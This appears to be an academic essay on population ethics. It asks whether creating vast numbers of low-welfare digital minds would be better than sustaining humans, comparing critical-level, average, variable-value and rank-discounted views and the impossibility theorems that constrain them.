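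Earlier writers usually set a higher critical level for humans, because humans can care about their past and future or because they live longer. Cato and Ishida reply that such biological facts do not settle a moral question. They imagine the Eloi, beings like us but with much lower cognitive capacity. If greater capacity raised the critical level, there would be some welfare level at which adding an Eloi made the world better and adding a human did not. They find this implausible, and suggest that the critical level may be lower for humans.

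Cato and Ishida prove that, if neither critical level is negative, their formula implies exactly one of two unwelcome conclusions. If the animals' critical level is zero, it implies what Patrick Williamson calls the animal repugnant conclusion, that for any number of humans with excellent lives, some larger number of animals with lives barely worth living would be better. If that level is positive, it implies the animal sadistic conclusion, that one human with a life worse than nothing can be better than any sufficiently large number of animals with lives worth living. Using different concave weighting functions for the two species does not avoid this result.

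The table below applies the formula to the standard case, without weighting.

| Human critical level | Digital critical level | Replace beats Keep when N exceeds | Minds at 1 needed to be worse than one human at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 75,000 | no number is enough |
| 0 | 25 | no number is enough | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | no number is enough | 3 |

In the first row, replacing humans takes fewer minds than under total utilitarianism, because the higher human level makes each human life count for less. One digital mind with welfare 1 would be better than any number of humans with welfare 24. Williamson calls a similar result for mayflies the flipped repugnant conclusion. Raising the digital level to 0.5 would technically avoid the animal repugnant conclusion, since minds with welfare 0.4 could never outweigh the humans. But 150,001 minds with welfare 1 would still outweigh them.

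A shared critical level of 25 would imply that the birth of a child at welfare level 20 makes the world worse. The second row avoids this implication and still excludes marginal minds. However, because its critical level for humans is zero, the original repugnant conclusion returns for human populations. The third row avoids that too, but it implies that adding a human at 40 makes the world better while adding a digital mind at 40 makes it worse.

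Cato and Ishida describe a "species-lexical" ranking as one way to avoid both animal conclusions. Human populations are compared first, by their critical-level scores, and other animals count only to break ties. If digital minds take the place of animals, as in the standard case, Keep is better than Shift and Replace, however many digital minds those contain, as long as the human critical level is below 100. Keep and Add tie on their human scores, so the digital critical level decides between them.

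Giving humans absolute priority protects them completely, but it also means that raising one human's welfare from 100 to 100.01 would take precedence over saving a billion digital minds from lives at −100. If the human critical level is 25, a world with only tormented digital minds would be better than a world with one human at 24, because the first world's human score is 0 and the second's is −1. Cato and Ishida acknowledge that this priority may be speciesist. They suggest that priority over insects might be justifiable even if priority over whales is not.

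### Substrate non-discrimination

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which counts against valuing humans and digital minds separately. It holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that giving moral importance to silicon or carbon in itself would be like giving it to skin colour. Under a companion principle, the same is true of beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so being designed would not make digital minds matter less.

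Suppose a computer emulates a human brain so closely that the emulation's life is just like a human's, both with a welfare level of 40. If the critical levels are 10 for humans and 50 for digital minds, adding the human improves the world and adding the emulation makes it worse. It is unclear why what a being is made of should affect whether it is good to create it if it does not affect how the being should be treated. Replying that moral status concerns only the treatment of existing beings does not explain this.

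A better reply is that most marginal minds would not be copies of humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle does not apply to minds whose abilities and experiences differ from ours, so we could put simple minds in one group and humans and their emulations in another. But grouping minds by human-like abilities would not protect biological humans in particular. If emulations needed fewer resources, we could raise the group's total by replacing biological humans with emulations, which would be an improvement under Hong's formula.

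Hong could also say that his formula does not give digital minds a lower status, because it applies the same function to both groups and gives priority to digital minds when they have the lower total. Still, a benefit can count for less when it goes to an emulation than when it goes to a human with an equally good life, just because other digital minds have a large combined welfare. Someone who accepts his judgement about the two job applicants may accept this too. But the applicant from the marginalised group has a claim based partly on past injustice, and humans would have no such claim merely because digital minds outnumbered them.

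Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that different people can owe different things to beings with the same status. Parents have special duties to their own children, and the creators of a digital mind might have special duties to it. Humans might similarly owe more to each other than to digital minds, although Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could become closer members of our communities than human strangers on the other side of the world. Special duties could justify reserving resources for humans. But Hong's argument depends on a world with humans being better than one without them, and special duties do not make it better.

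## Averages, rank weights and the impossibility theorems

In Hong's theory, the value of adding a digital mind depends on how much welfare other digital minds have. Three older kinds of rule also make the value of a new life depend on who else exists, without sorting individuals into groups. Average views rank outcomes by average welfare, variable-value views let extra lives count for less as the population grows, and rank-discounted views give a life less weight the more beings there are who are worse off than the one living it. With the functions used below, all three rank Keep above Add, Shift and Replace, however many marginal minds those outcomes contain. But these rankings can reverse if we also count beings who exist elsewhere or lived in the past.

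### The average of weighted welfare

Average prioritarianism divides the prioritarian sum by the number of individuals. With the square root, Keep scores 10. Adding 1,000 minds at level 1 raises the sum from 10,000 to 11,000 but doubles the population, so the average falls to 5.5, the same as if everyone were at level 30.25. Shift always scores less than 8, and Replace scores 1 however many minds it contains.

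Adding a constant to the weighting function changes the critical level in the prioritarian sum, but it does not change the ranking by averages, because using √w − 2 instead of √w lowers every average by 2. This is why a critical level makes no difference to an average view, as Asheim and Zuber (2014) note in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*. On such a view, a new life improves the outcome only if it raises the average. In Keep, its welfare must therefore be above 100, and a child at 99 would make things worse. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, give the example of a professor in a rich country. If the only other person who ever lived was slightly happier than the professor, an average view implies that the professor's existence would make the world worse.

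On the average view, the number of minds also has no value in itself. Keep is no better than a world with one human at 100, and a world with a single digital mind at 101 is better than one with all thousand humans. Asheim and Zuber call this kind of result the reverse repugnant conclusion. Replacing the humans with any number of marginal minds would make things worse on this view, but replacing them with one slightly happier mind would be an improvement. If we had a fixed budget and an otherwise empty world, the average view implies that we should spend everything on one giant mind.

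If everyone is at −100, adding minds at −50 raises the average, so creating beings who suffer can count as an improvement. The view also implies the sadistic conclusion. On the plain average of welfare, adding one mind at −100 to Keep is better than adding three minds at 1. With the prioritarian function 1 − exp(−w/50), adding the mind at −100 is better than adding nine minds at 1.

### Lives that count for less as numbers grow

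In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise between total and average views. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) explains that his variable-value principles behave like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave a full formula in 1986, which multiplies average welfare by f(m), a function of the population size m that never decreases. The formula gives total utilitarianism if f(m) equals m and average utilitarianism if f is constant. It avoids the repugnant conclusion only if f has an upper bound.

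Suppose f(m) = 1,000m/(m + 1,000), which is close to m for small populations and never reaches 1,000. Multiplying this by the average of √w gives Keep a score of 5,000, and adding 1,000 minds at level 1 lowers the score to about 3,667. This f ranks outcomes the same way as averaging √w over the population plus a constant thousand extra beings at level zero. In Keep, adding a life improves the outcome if its welfare level is above 25.

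How well the view protects humans depends on how many humans there are. The table shows how many minds at level 1 are needed to match a given number of humans at level 100.

| Humans at 100 | Prioritarian sum | Variable-value view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | about 110 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 111 | 1,110 | 1,110,000 |
| 112 | 1,120 | no number is enough |

The view avoids the repugnant conclusion because some human populations are large enough that no number of marginal minds can outweigh them. Outweighing a very small human population takes only slightly more minds than it does under the prioritarian sum, but the gap widens quickly. It takes ten times as many minds to outweigh 100 humans, and a thousand times as many to outweigh 111.

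Bossert and his co-authors show that this escape leads to the sadistic conclusion. Their theorem covers a wide class of rules, including average, critical-level and variable-value views. Any rule in this class that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one if it has what they call the limit property. A rule has this property if adding enough people at one welfare level to any population makes the result roughly as good as if everyone were at that level. Variable-value views imply the sadistic conclusion because f barely rises once the population is large. The view then behaves like an average, and adding many slightly good lives can lower a high average more than adding one bad life does.

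Spears and Stefánsson raise a different problem, with the size of the ceiling. Suppose ten billion humans are at level 100. With a ceiling of 1,000, the view is almost the same as an average view, so adding a human at 99 makes the world worse. For adding a human at 64 to make the world better, the ceiling must exceed 2.5 billion. But then a large enough number of minds at level 1 is better than 277 million humans at 100. These figures are illustrative, but Spears and Stefánsson prove a general version. If the future is long and prosperous, variable-value views imply either that adding excellent lives is bad or that many particular instances of the repugnant conclusion are true.

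They adapt the argument from the economist Matthew Rabin's work on risk. Rabin showed that, under expected utility theory, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount at all. A utility function curved enough to explain the first refusal implies implausibly strong risk aversion when the stakes are large.

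### Weights that depend on rank

Asheim and Zuber propose a rule that orders lives from worst to best and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. In its simplest form, the score is:

βw₍₁₎ + β²w₍₂₎ + … + βᵐw₍ₘ₎

Here w₍₁₎ is the lowest welfare level, w₍₂₎ the next lowest, and β a number between 0 and 1. The full version applies an increasing function to each welfare level and subtracts the function's value at a level c. If β is close to 1, the rule approaches critical-level utilitarianism. If β is close to 0, the ranking depends almost entirely on the worst-off life. Like prioritarianism, the rule favours the worse off, but a person's weight depends on how many people are worse off than she is, not on her own welfare level.

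Suppose β is 0.99 and we leave welfare unweighted. Keep scores about 9,900. If we add 1,000 minds at level 1, they take the first thousand ranks and push the humans to ranks 1,001 to 2,000, where each human's weight is less than a twenty-thousandth of what it was. The score falls to about 99, and the humans contribute only 0.43 of that. Raising each mind's welfare by 0.01 would then raise the score more than doubling every human's welfare would.

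Adding even one marginal mind lowers the score by 98, nearly as much as taking one unit from every human. The effective critical level rises with the number of well-off people. It is 1 with one human at 100, about 50 with 69 such humans, and 99.996 with a thousand. So in Keep, adding a human at 99 makes things worse, as it does on the average view.

This rule avoids the repugnant conclusion because the weights add up to a finite number. With β at 0.99 they always sum to less than 99, so any number of minds at level 1 will score less than one human at 100, who scores 99. The limit applies to good human lives too, and the second 500 humans in Keep add less than 1% to its score. A later paper by Asheim and Zuber, *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2022), presents rank-discounting as a way to avoid two tyrannies, one in which large numbers of better-off people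 decide everything and one in which a single worst-off person does.

Asheim and Zuber also consider how many people to create with a fixed stock of resources. Suppose there is enough to keep 1,000 minds at level zero, and each mind's value is a sharply curved function of its resources (a constant minus the reciprocal of its share, with the constant set so that a life at level zero has no value). The prioritarian sum is then highest with 500 minds, each with twice the resources needed for level zero. The rank-discounted sum, with β at 0.99, is highest with only 217 minds, each with about 4.6 times that amount.

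Bossert and colleagues show that the rule still implies the sadistic conclusion. In the example, adding one mind at −100 to Keep is better than adding three at 1. But unlike critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level, the rule avoids Arrhenius's very sadistic conclusion, that any population of terrible lives is better than some population of good ones. If c is 25, marginal minds can subtract at most 2,376 from the score, while a thousand lives at −100 subtract more than 12,000.

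### Beings who exist in any case

So far the standard case has assumed that nobody exists except the thousand humans and the digital minds. This makes no difference to a rule that adds up values life by life, but it greatly affects an average.

If a million beings at 0.25, perhaps small animals, exist whatever we choose, the average of √w in Keep is only about 0.51. Adding a mind at level 1, where √w is 1, raises that average, so Add becomes better than Keep. The average view also no longer prevents marginal minds from outweighing humans. Shift is better than Keep once n exceeds about 4,077, and Replace is better than Keep once N exceeds about 19,348. These break-even points are higher than those for the prioritarian sum but far below those for total utilitarianism.

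Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this happens generally. As the unaffected background population grows, average utilitarianism and variable-value views come to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level at the background's average welfare. Averages of weighted welfare come to agree with critical-level prioritarianism. In the example, the critical level is 0.25 and the break-even point for Shift approaches 4,000.

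Tarsney and Thomas estimate very conservatively that the real background population includes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and that the total rises to at least 5 × 10²⁰ if it includes all vertebrates over the last 500 million years. Most of these animals lived short lives, and many died in infancy, so their average welfare may be close to zero or slightly negative. In that case, the average view would have roughly the same break-even points as the prioritarian sum, which favours marginal minds more strongly than total utilitarianism does.

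The background might instead consist mostly of advanced alien civilizations. If they are numerous and live well, the critical level is high, and adding low-welfare minds makes an outcome worse. Tarsney and Thomas think such civilizations could have almost any average level of welfare. Whether we should create digital minds might then depend on how well aliens live in places we can never reach, which is an uncomfortable result.

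They also cite an estimate that a civilization spread across space could support 10⁵² digital lives of a hundred subjective years each. Past animals on Earth would be a negligible background population for a choice on that scale. The average view would behave like a critical-level view only if there were a much larger population elsewhere. Such a population may exist, since at least 99% of the universe is beyond our reach.

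Giving simple animals less weight shrinks the background population. If a mouse counts as a fiftieth of a human, the estimate for mammals falls only to about 10¹⁶. Weighting by both lifespan and the number of cortical neurons lowers it to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population.

Another option is to average only over lives that our choices could affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who do this can work against each other. Suppose Ann must create either someone at level 0 who will live and die before Ben makes his choice, or someone at −1 who will live after it. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If she creates the person at −1, Ben must count that life, so he creates the three people at 5,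 for an average of 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both of them would prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

Rank-discounting responds differently to a background population. Background beings who are worse off than everyone in the standard case do not change the ranking of the options, because they reduce the weight of all the higher lives in the same proportion. Better-off beings can reverse it. If a million beings at level 200 exist in any case, Replace with up to 69 minds at level 1 is better than Keep. Any added life below 200 then lowers the score by moving the happier beings to ranks with less weight, and the thousand humans move them much further than 69 minds do.

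Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large background population, Asheim and Zuber's rule comes to agree with a view that gives absolute priority to the worse off. They also identify the "Snobbish Conclusion", that adding one excellent life, just below the best that already exist, can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. This already happens with the thousand humans in Keep and β at 0.99. Adding one human at 99 makes the outcome worse, even if any number of minds at 200 are added too. "This seems crazy to us," they write, and it is hard to disagree. If the weights levelled off above zero instead of falling towards it, the rule would come to agree with total utilitarianism, so it would no longer limit the weight of large numbers of marginal minds.

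### Arrhenius's theorem

Every rule considered so far has at least one unwelcome result. In 2000, Arrhenius proved that this is unavoidable for any ranking based only on welfare that meets certain conditions. In plain words, they are:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
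3. For some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.
4. The ranking does not imply the repugnant conclusion.
5. The ranking does not imply the sadistic conclusion.
6. A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

No ranking can meet all six if it is transitive and complete, meaning that it compares every pair of outcomes. The next table shows what some of the main views give up.

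| View | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, the prioritarian sum, Crisp's two-score ranking, Adler's preferred claims view | 4 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism and prioritarianism, critical-level sufficientarianism | 5 |
| Average views, variable-value views with a ceiling | 5 |
| The shortfall-only view | 1 and 5 |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | 5, and also 3 where many others are badly off |
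| Sufficientarianism with a threshold of 0 and a critical level of 25 | 3 |
| Critical ranges that start at zero | completeness |
| Group prioritarianism | completeness between groups, and 4 within a group |
| Pluralist prioritarianism, counting only people who exist in both outcomes | transitivity |

The entries for critical levels and ranges assume that these extend well above the level of marginal minds. One sufficientarian view gives up the third condition because it puts absolute priority on preventing bad lives. Someone who worries mainly about digital minds suffering may find this condition the easiest to give up.

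A short proof by Bossert and colleagues shows how the conflict starts. Suppose Keep is at least as good as Replace, however many minds at level 1 Replace contains. A population at 1 is better than one of the same size at 0.9. By the limit property, if the population is large enough, having everyone at 0.9 is at least as good as having a thousand humans at 100 and everyone else at 0.8. So Keep is better than the same thousand humans together with a great many minds at 0.8. Adding lives worth living therefore makes the outcome worse, even though it harms nobody. To avoid this, we must accept the repugnant conclusion or deny the limit property.

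The philosopher Theodore Sider described a rule that denies it. He ordered good lives from best to worst, gave the best-off the most weight, and weighted bad lives separately. With β at 0.99, Add is always very slightly better than Keep, while Keep is better than Shift and Replace whatever the number of marginal minds. No other ranking in this section both favors adding minds when humans are no worse off and protects humans from being outweighed by them. However, the rule violates the sixth condition, and also the third where many excellent lives exist. Two people at 99.5 and 0.1 rank above two people at 50, although their total welfare is lower. Spears and Stefánsson note that Sider rejected the rule because of results like this. The rule is the reverse of prioritarianism, since a unit of welfare counts most when it goes to the best-off.

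### Adding lives to an existing population

The usual definition of the repugnant conclusion compares two whole populations. Budolfson and Spears argue that it should also cover choices about which lives to add to a population that exists anyway. On their broader definition, a view implies a repugnant conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives, there is some existing population to which adding enough lives barely worth living would be better than adding the excellent ones.

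The average view does imply this. If a million beings at 0.25 already exist, adding 19,349 minds at level 1 is better than adding the thousand humans. The view can even favor adding lives that are not good. If the existing million are at −10 and we use the plain average, adding 11,112 beings at zero is better than adding a thousand humans at 100, because the larger group raises the average more. Budolfson and Spears deny that total utilitarianism does worse than the average view in this respect, since it avoids this second result.

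Their proof relies on a principle they call Convergence in Equivalence, which resembles the limit property. It holds that adding enough lives at one welfare level brings a population as close as we like to being as good as if everyone were at that level. Total, average and variable-value views satisfy this principle in both their utilitarian and prioritarian versions, so they also imply a very repugnant conclusion, in which the option with the marginal lives also contains lives full of suffering.

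On a critical-level view with a critical level of 25, adding a mind at level 1 always lowers the utilitarian score by 24, so it is never an improvement, whoever else exists. Budolfson and Spears acknowledge that such views meet one of their assumptions only if we rescale welfare, as Broome does. If zero on the new scale is the critical level, a life at 26 on the old scale is barely above zero on the new one. The repugnant conclusion on the new scale is therefore the same as the critical-level repugnant conclusion on the old scale.

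Budolfson and Spears also define an extended version, which critical-level views imply without rescaling. In this version, it can be better to add terrible lives and give each member of a huge existing population a tiny benefit than to add excellent lives. Suppose we can either add a thousand humans at welfare 100, or add a thousand minds at −100 and raise every existing being's welfare by 0.001. Critical-level and total utilitarianism both favour the second option if more than 200 million beings receive the benefit.

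Absolute priority below a threshold does not always prevent this. If the 0.001 goes to minds at level 1 and the threshold is 25, critical-level sufficientarianism with unweighted shortfalls favours the second option once there are more than 125 million such minds. With a threshold of zero, gains to minds at level 1 could never justify creating minds in agony, because only gains to beings with bad lives could. Such a trade may be easier to accept, since it reduces suffering for some while creating it for others.

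Budolfson and Spears extend the complaint to views, like those Parfit explored, that rank some goods above any amount of lesser ones. On such a view, one more minute of opera for one person could matter more than whether everyone else has a pleasant life of muzak and potatoes or a life of constant, severe intestinal pain.

### Must a theory avoid the repugnant conclusion?

If no plausible view avoids the repugnant conclusion, as Budolfson and Spears argue, we can drop Arrhenius's fourth condition. His theorem is then no longer a problem, and total utilitarianism and the prioritarian sum both remain possible. In 2021, a large group of philosophers and economists published a statement in *Utilitas* saying that theories of population ethics should not be required to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Its first author was Stéphane Zuber, who had helped devise rank-discounting as a way to escape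 that conclusion.

Budolfson and Spears cite the statement in connection with two further arguments. The first is the familiar one that our intuitions about very large numbers may be unreliable. The second comes from several papers arguing that reasonable principles for choosing between gambles lead towards some kind of sum, and hence towards repugnant conclusions. If they are right, anyone who rejects the sum must also reject a principle that seems sensible when population size is not at issue.

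The claim that every view is in the same position depends on the broader definition. Some of the cases it covers don't involve lives barely worth living, and the extended version is mainly an objection to adding up tiny benefits. A person can accept that tiny benefits add up and still think it wrong to replace humans with marginal minds, because she cares about what kinds of lives the future contains. Critical-level utilitarianism is consistent with both beliefs. She must concede that her view has some repugnant implications, but she can say that it lacks the one that matters for this choice.

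The *Utilitas* statement is also compatible with comparing views by how readily they lead to the conclusion. Someone can deny that a theory must avoid the conclusion without believing that the conclusion is true, and can still think it matters whether 10,000 marginal minds would be enough or ten million would be needed.

Budolfson and Spears suggest that policymakers can compare options without settling which theory of population ethics is correct. Policymakers should calculate the value of each option as (u − c) × mᵅ for a range of values of c and α, and look for options that do well across that range. Here m is the population size and u is the welfare level at which an equal population of that size would be just as good. When c is zero, an exponent of 1 gives a total view and an exponent of 0 an average view. In climate policy, they think all plausible values would support cutting emissions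 as fast as is politically feasible.

The verdict on replacing humans with marginal minds depends on α, c and the number of minds. With c at zero, Replace beats Keep above 100,000 minds if α is 1, above ten million if α is ½, and above a hundred billion if α is ¼. If α is 0 or c is at least 1, no number is enough. A future with a billion marginal minds would therefore be better than Keep on some of these settings and worse on others.

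## Whether a verdict against creation protects human shares

Views that rank Keep above Shift and Replace might seem to protect humans' share of the world's resources, although none of them is about shares. The argument would run as follows:

1. The correct view ranks outcomes with fewer marginal minds above outcomes with more.
2. The people who decide whether to create digital minds act on this ranking.
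3. Fewer digital minds therefore exist and have claims on resources.
4. Humans therefore keep more.

Because the prioritarian sum favours adding marginal minds, it doesn't support this argument. Critical-level views support the argument's first step if the level is above 1, as do sufficientarian rules that count every life below the threshold as a loss. Even then, humans could lose most of what they have to minds that the ranking doesn't exclude, or to minds that someone creates despite it.

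### Better minds instead of fewer

With a critical level of 25, no number of minds at level 1 can make Shift better than Keep. A company that accepted this ranking could still build minds at level 36. On critical-level utilitarianism, each such mind adds 11, so 3,273 outweigh the human loss of 36,000. With square-root weighting, each mind adds 1 and each human's loss counts for 2, so more than 2,000 minds are enough.

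If the company's minds have low welfare only because it deletes them early, it might be able to bring them to level 36 at little cost by running them for longer. At the rate assumed earlier, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would reach 36 in about ten and a half days.

In other cases better minds would need more resources. Suppose the resources a mind uses rise with the square of its welfare level, as in the earlier formula when a is ½. A mind at 36 then uses 1,296 times the resources of a mind at 1, so a data centre can hold far fewer of them. But a full data centre takes the same land and electricity from humans whichever minds it runs. A critical level could therefore greatly reduce the number of minds without leaving humans any better off.

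### Claims that arise after creation

Shulman and Bostrom ask separately how to view the prospect of creating minds with very strong claims and how to respond if such minds already exist. A critical level matters only for the first question, because it makes no difference when the same individuals exist in every outcome.

Suppose Add contains 3,125 minds at level 1, and each unit of welfare taken from a human raises a mind by one unit. Raising all the minds to 25 takes 24 × 3,125 = 75,000 units, which is what the thousand humans have above 25, so every human falls from 100 to 25. With a sufficiency threshold of 25, this transfer is an improvement because it leaves nobody with less than enough.

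| View | Creating the 3,125 minds | Best division once they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | better | all divisions are equally good |
| Square-root prioritarianism | better | everyone at 25 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism (c = 25) | worse | all divisions are equally good |
| Critical-level prioritarianism (c = 25) | worse | everyone at 25 |
| Shortfall-only view, critical-level sufficientarianism (θ = 25) | worse | everyone at 25 |

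Some of the views most opposed to creating the minds are also among those that would take the most from humans here once the minds exist. The two verdicts are consistent, because both come from concern about lives at a low level. But someone who adopts such a view to protect humans is relying entirely on nobody creating the minds. With 10,000 minds instead of 3,125, there wouldn't be enough for everyone to reach 25, and the views with square-root weighting would put everyone at 10.

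The figures change if each unit taken from humans gives digital minds ten. Raising 3,125 minds to 25 then takes only 7.5 units from each human. On the shortfall-only view, no further transfer is an improvement, so humans can stay at 92.5. Critical-level sufficientarianism uses welfare above the threshold to break ties, and with square-root weighting it favours further transfers until humans are at 25 and minds at 241. Ordinary square-root prioritarianism favours continuing until humans are at about 3 and minds at about 311. Total utilitarianism now favours taking everything from the humans.

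On the other hand, some marginal minds may be unable to benefit at all. If a tiny mind is already doing as well as it can, its low level is no reason to give it more. Minds that could live much better would have the strongest claims, such as those that companies delete after a few hours.

### Avoiding the claims by avoiding the minds

If we can foresee these claims, that might be a reason not to create the minds. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues this way about "post-persons", beings who would have higher moral status than ordinary people and whose needs we can avoid creating by not creating them. He assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserved, but they might still be entitled to sacrifice some of us for large benefits to themselves, much as humans think themselves entitled to use monkeys in lethal medical experiments. Those decisions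 would be morally correct, so we could not complain about them, only about the earlier decision to create post-persons, which nobody was obliged to make.

On prioritarian and sufficientarian views, marginal minds could have strong claims without having a higher status than humans, simply because they are badly off and there could be so many of them. Agar's reasoning applies here too, and it protects human shares more directly than a critical level does. It counts against creating any minds whose claims would take a great deal from humans, including minds at 36, but not against creating minds that would never need anything from us.

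*The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas 2012) gives two replies to Agar. Agar infers that post-persons would leave us worse off overall because humans have left monkeys worse off. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so they might compensate us for any harm. He also thinks the value of the new lives could outweigh the harm. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals. Persons would make the animals' lives worse, but it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong, since many would have rich and fulfilling lives. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) similarly objects that Agar's argument is biased in favour of ordinary persons.

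Digital minds might well compensate humans, since their work could make humans much richer. The appeal to rich and fulfilling lives is weaker when the new lives are barely worth living. With a critical level of 25, such lives don't add value that could outweigh a harm to humans. So a verdict against creating them helps humans by removing one justification for imposing losses on humans. It doesn't remove that justification when the new minds would have splendid lives.

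### One creator is enough

A ranking of outcomes has no effect on people who reject it. If each of a hundred developers had an independent 1% chance of creating digital minds, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Since software is easy to copy, that developer could produce as many minds as its hardware allowed, and anyone allocating resources later would have to take them all into account.

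Even if some of the minds are created, others might be prevented. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 post, argues that prevention comes in degrees, as it does with crime and disease. This is convincing if the aim is to avoid mistreating digital minds, because each one prevented is one fewer to mistreat. But human shares can stay low even when most of the minds are prevented. If a thousand humans at 100 divided their welfare equally with a million minds at 1, everyone would end up at about 1.1. Preventing 99% of the minds would raise this to 10, still a tenth of what the humans had.

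Even if no low-welfare digital minds were created, human incomes might not be secure. A program that does a job more cheaply than a person pushes down wages whether or not it has any welfare. If companies filled their data centres with systems that felt nothing, humans could lose just as much land, electricity and paid work. The gains would go to whoever owned the systems, and how much other humans kept would depend on taxes and property law.

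### Property, basic income and votes

Property rights could protect humans even from transfers that would make the world better. Shulman and Bostrom note that under many deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, giving away one's own possessions goes beyond duty, and redistributing other people's is impermissible. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* is more cautious, mentioning an argument that contractualist theories, usually classed as deontological, can require us to help others as much as utilitarianism does.

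Several widely accepted principles could also leave humans much worse off, even without any appeal to total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a universal basic income, introduced because AI has put people out of work. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans and multiply quickly, equal payments would soon have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead paid for whatever gave the greatest benefit, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

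Suppose a state has 240,000 units to spend each month, and a human needs 120 to survive while a digital mind needs 1. This is the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. If the state divides the units equally among a thousand humans and a thousand minds, each receives 120, just enough for the humans. With one more mind, every human falls short, while each mind receives almost 120 times what it needs.

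*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many states pay benefits to disabled people that others can't claim, and few people consider this unfair. If humans need more than digital minds do, the state could pay humans more. In the example, payments according to need would support the thousand humans and 120,000 minds. This is a large improvement, but if the number of minds kept growing, the cost of supporting them would eventually exceed any fixed budget. A state that wanted everyone to have enough would still have to limit how many minds people could create or find another way to pay for them.

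Voting creates a similar difficulty. If each digital mind has a vote, a large majority of digital voters could change tax and property law. Property rights may then protect humans only as long as digital minds choose to respect them. Shulman and Bostrom also mention contractarian theories, on which humans might deserve a large share because they were powerful when the terms were set. But these theories would offer humans little if digital minds later became more powerful.

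### The 99.99% compromise

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into welfare, and giving 99.99% to such minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the mixed policy is about 99.99% as good as giving the minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest it might be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer. If we don't know which side will prevail, or which is right, both sides have reason to prefer the mixed policy to a gamble between the extremes.

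*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the figure of 90%. Presumably they assume that extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich, but Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that a future civilization might invent expensive ways for humans to live much better. A 0.01% share would also leave humans with less in total than they have now unless the economy's output grows at least 10,000-fold.

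The compromise would also fail to satisfy someone with a critical level of 25 if the digital share goes to marginal minds. On her view, filling almost the whole world with minds at level 1 is about 99.99% as bad as filling all of it, so she would insist on better lives as well as a human share. If the resources a mind needs rise with the square of its welfare, she would do best to create minds at 50. Each needs 2,500 times the resources of a mind at 1, so the total welfare would be only a fiftieth as large. A total utilitarian would lose 0.01% of the possible value by agreeing to the human share, but 98% of the rest by agreeing to create minds at 50. If larger minds produced more welfare from the same resources, the two would disagree much less.

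The arrangement would also have to last after digital minds outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom say one way to achieve this is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They compare protecting humans in this way to protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly or the white rhino. One objection is that designing minds to favour our interests is manipulative, as altering children's genes to make them respect their elders might be. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers must choose some preferences for a new mind, since there is no natural default. They add that a digital mind might not have the hidden conflicting desires that such a child could have. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin regard willing servitude as an open problem. It can seem wrong to create beings designed to serve others happily, but it is hard to explain why.

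### Uncertainty between population theories

Few people can be sure which theory of population ethics is correct. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, examine the proposal that we should treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each theory, we multiply how much better one option is than another under that theory by how likely we think the theory is to be true, then add the results. This requires a common scale for the theories. One way to set it is to assume that helping people who already exist has the same value under each theory.

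Other approaches are simpler but have drawbacks. If we acted only on the theory we think most likely, and our credence in it were just 10%, we might choose an option that we were 90% sure was much worse. Telling people to act on whichever theory is true doesn't help someone who doesn't know which one that is.

Greaves and Ord find that splitting credence among several critical-level theories has the same effect as holding a single one with the average critical level. Someone with 96% credence in total utilitarianism, where the critical level is zero, and 4% in a critical level of 25 has an effective level of 1. For her, creating a mind at welfare level 1 is neutral, and any more credence in the higher level would count against it. If both theories give priority to the worse off through square-root weighting, this threshold rises from 4% to 20%, so the case for creating the mind is harder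 to overturn. No split of credence between the two theories would count against creating a mind at welfare level 36, which is above both critical levels.

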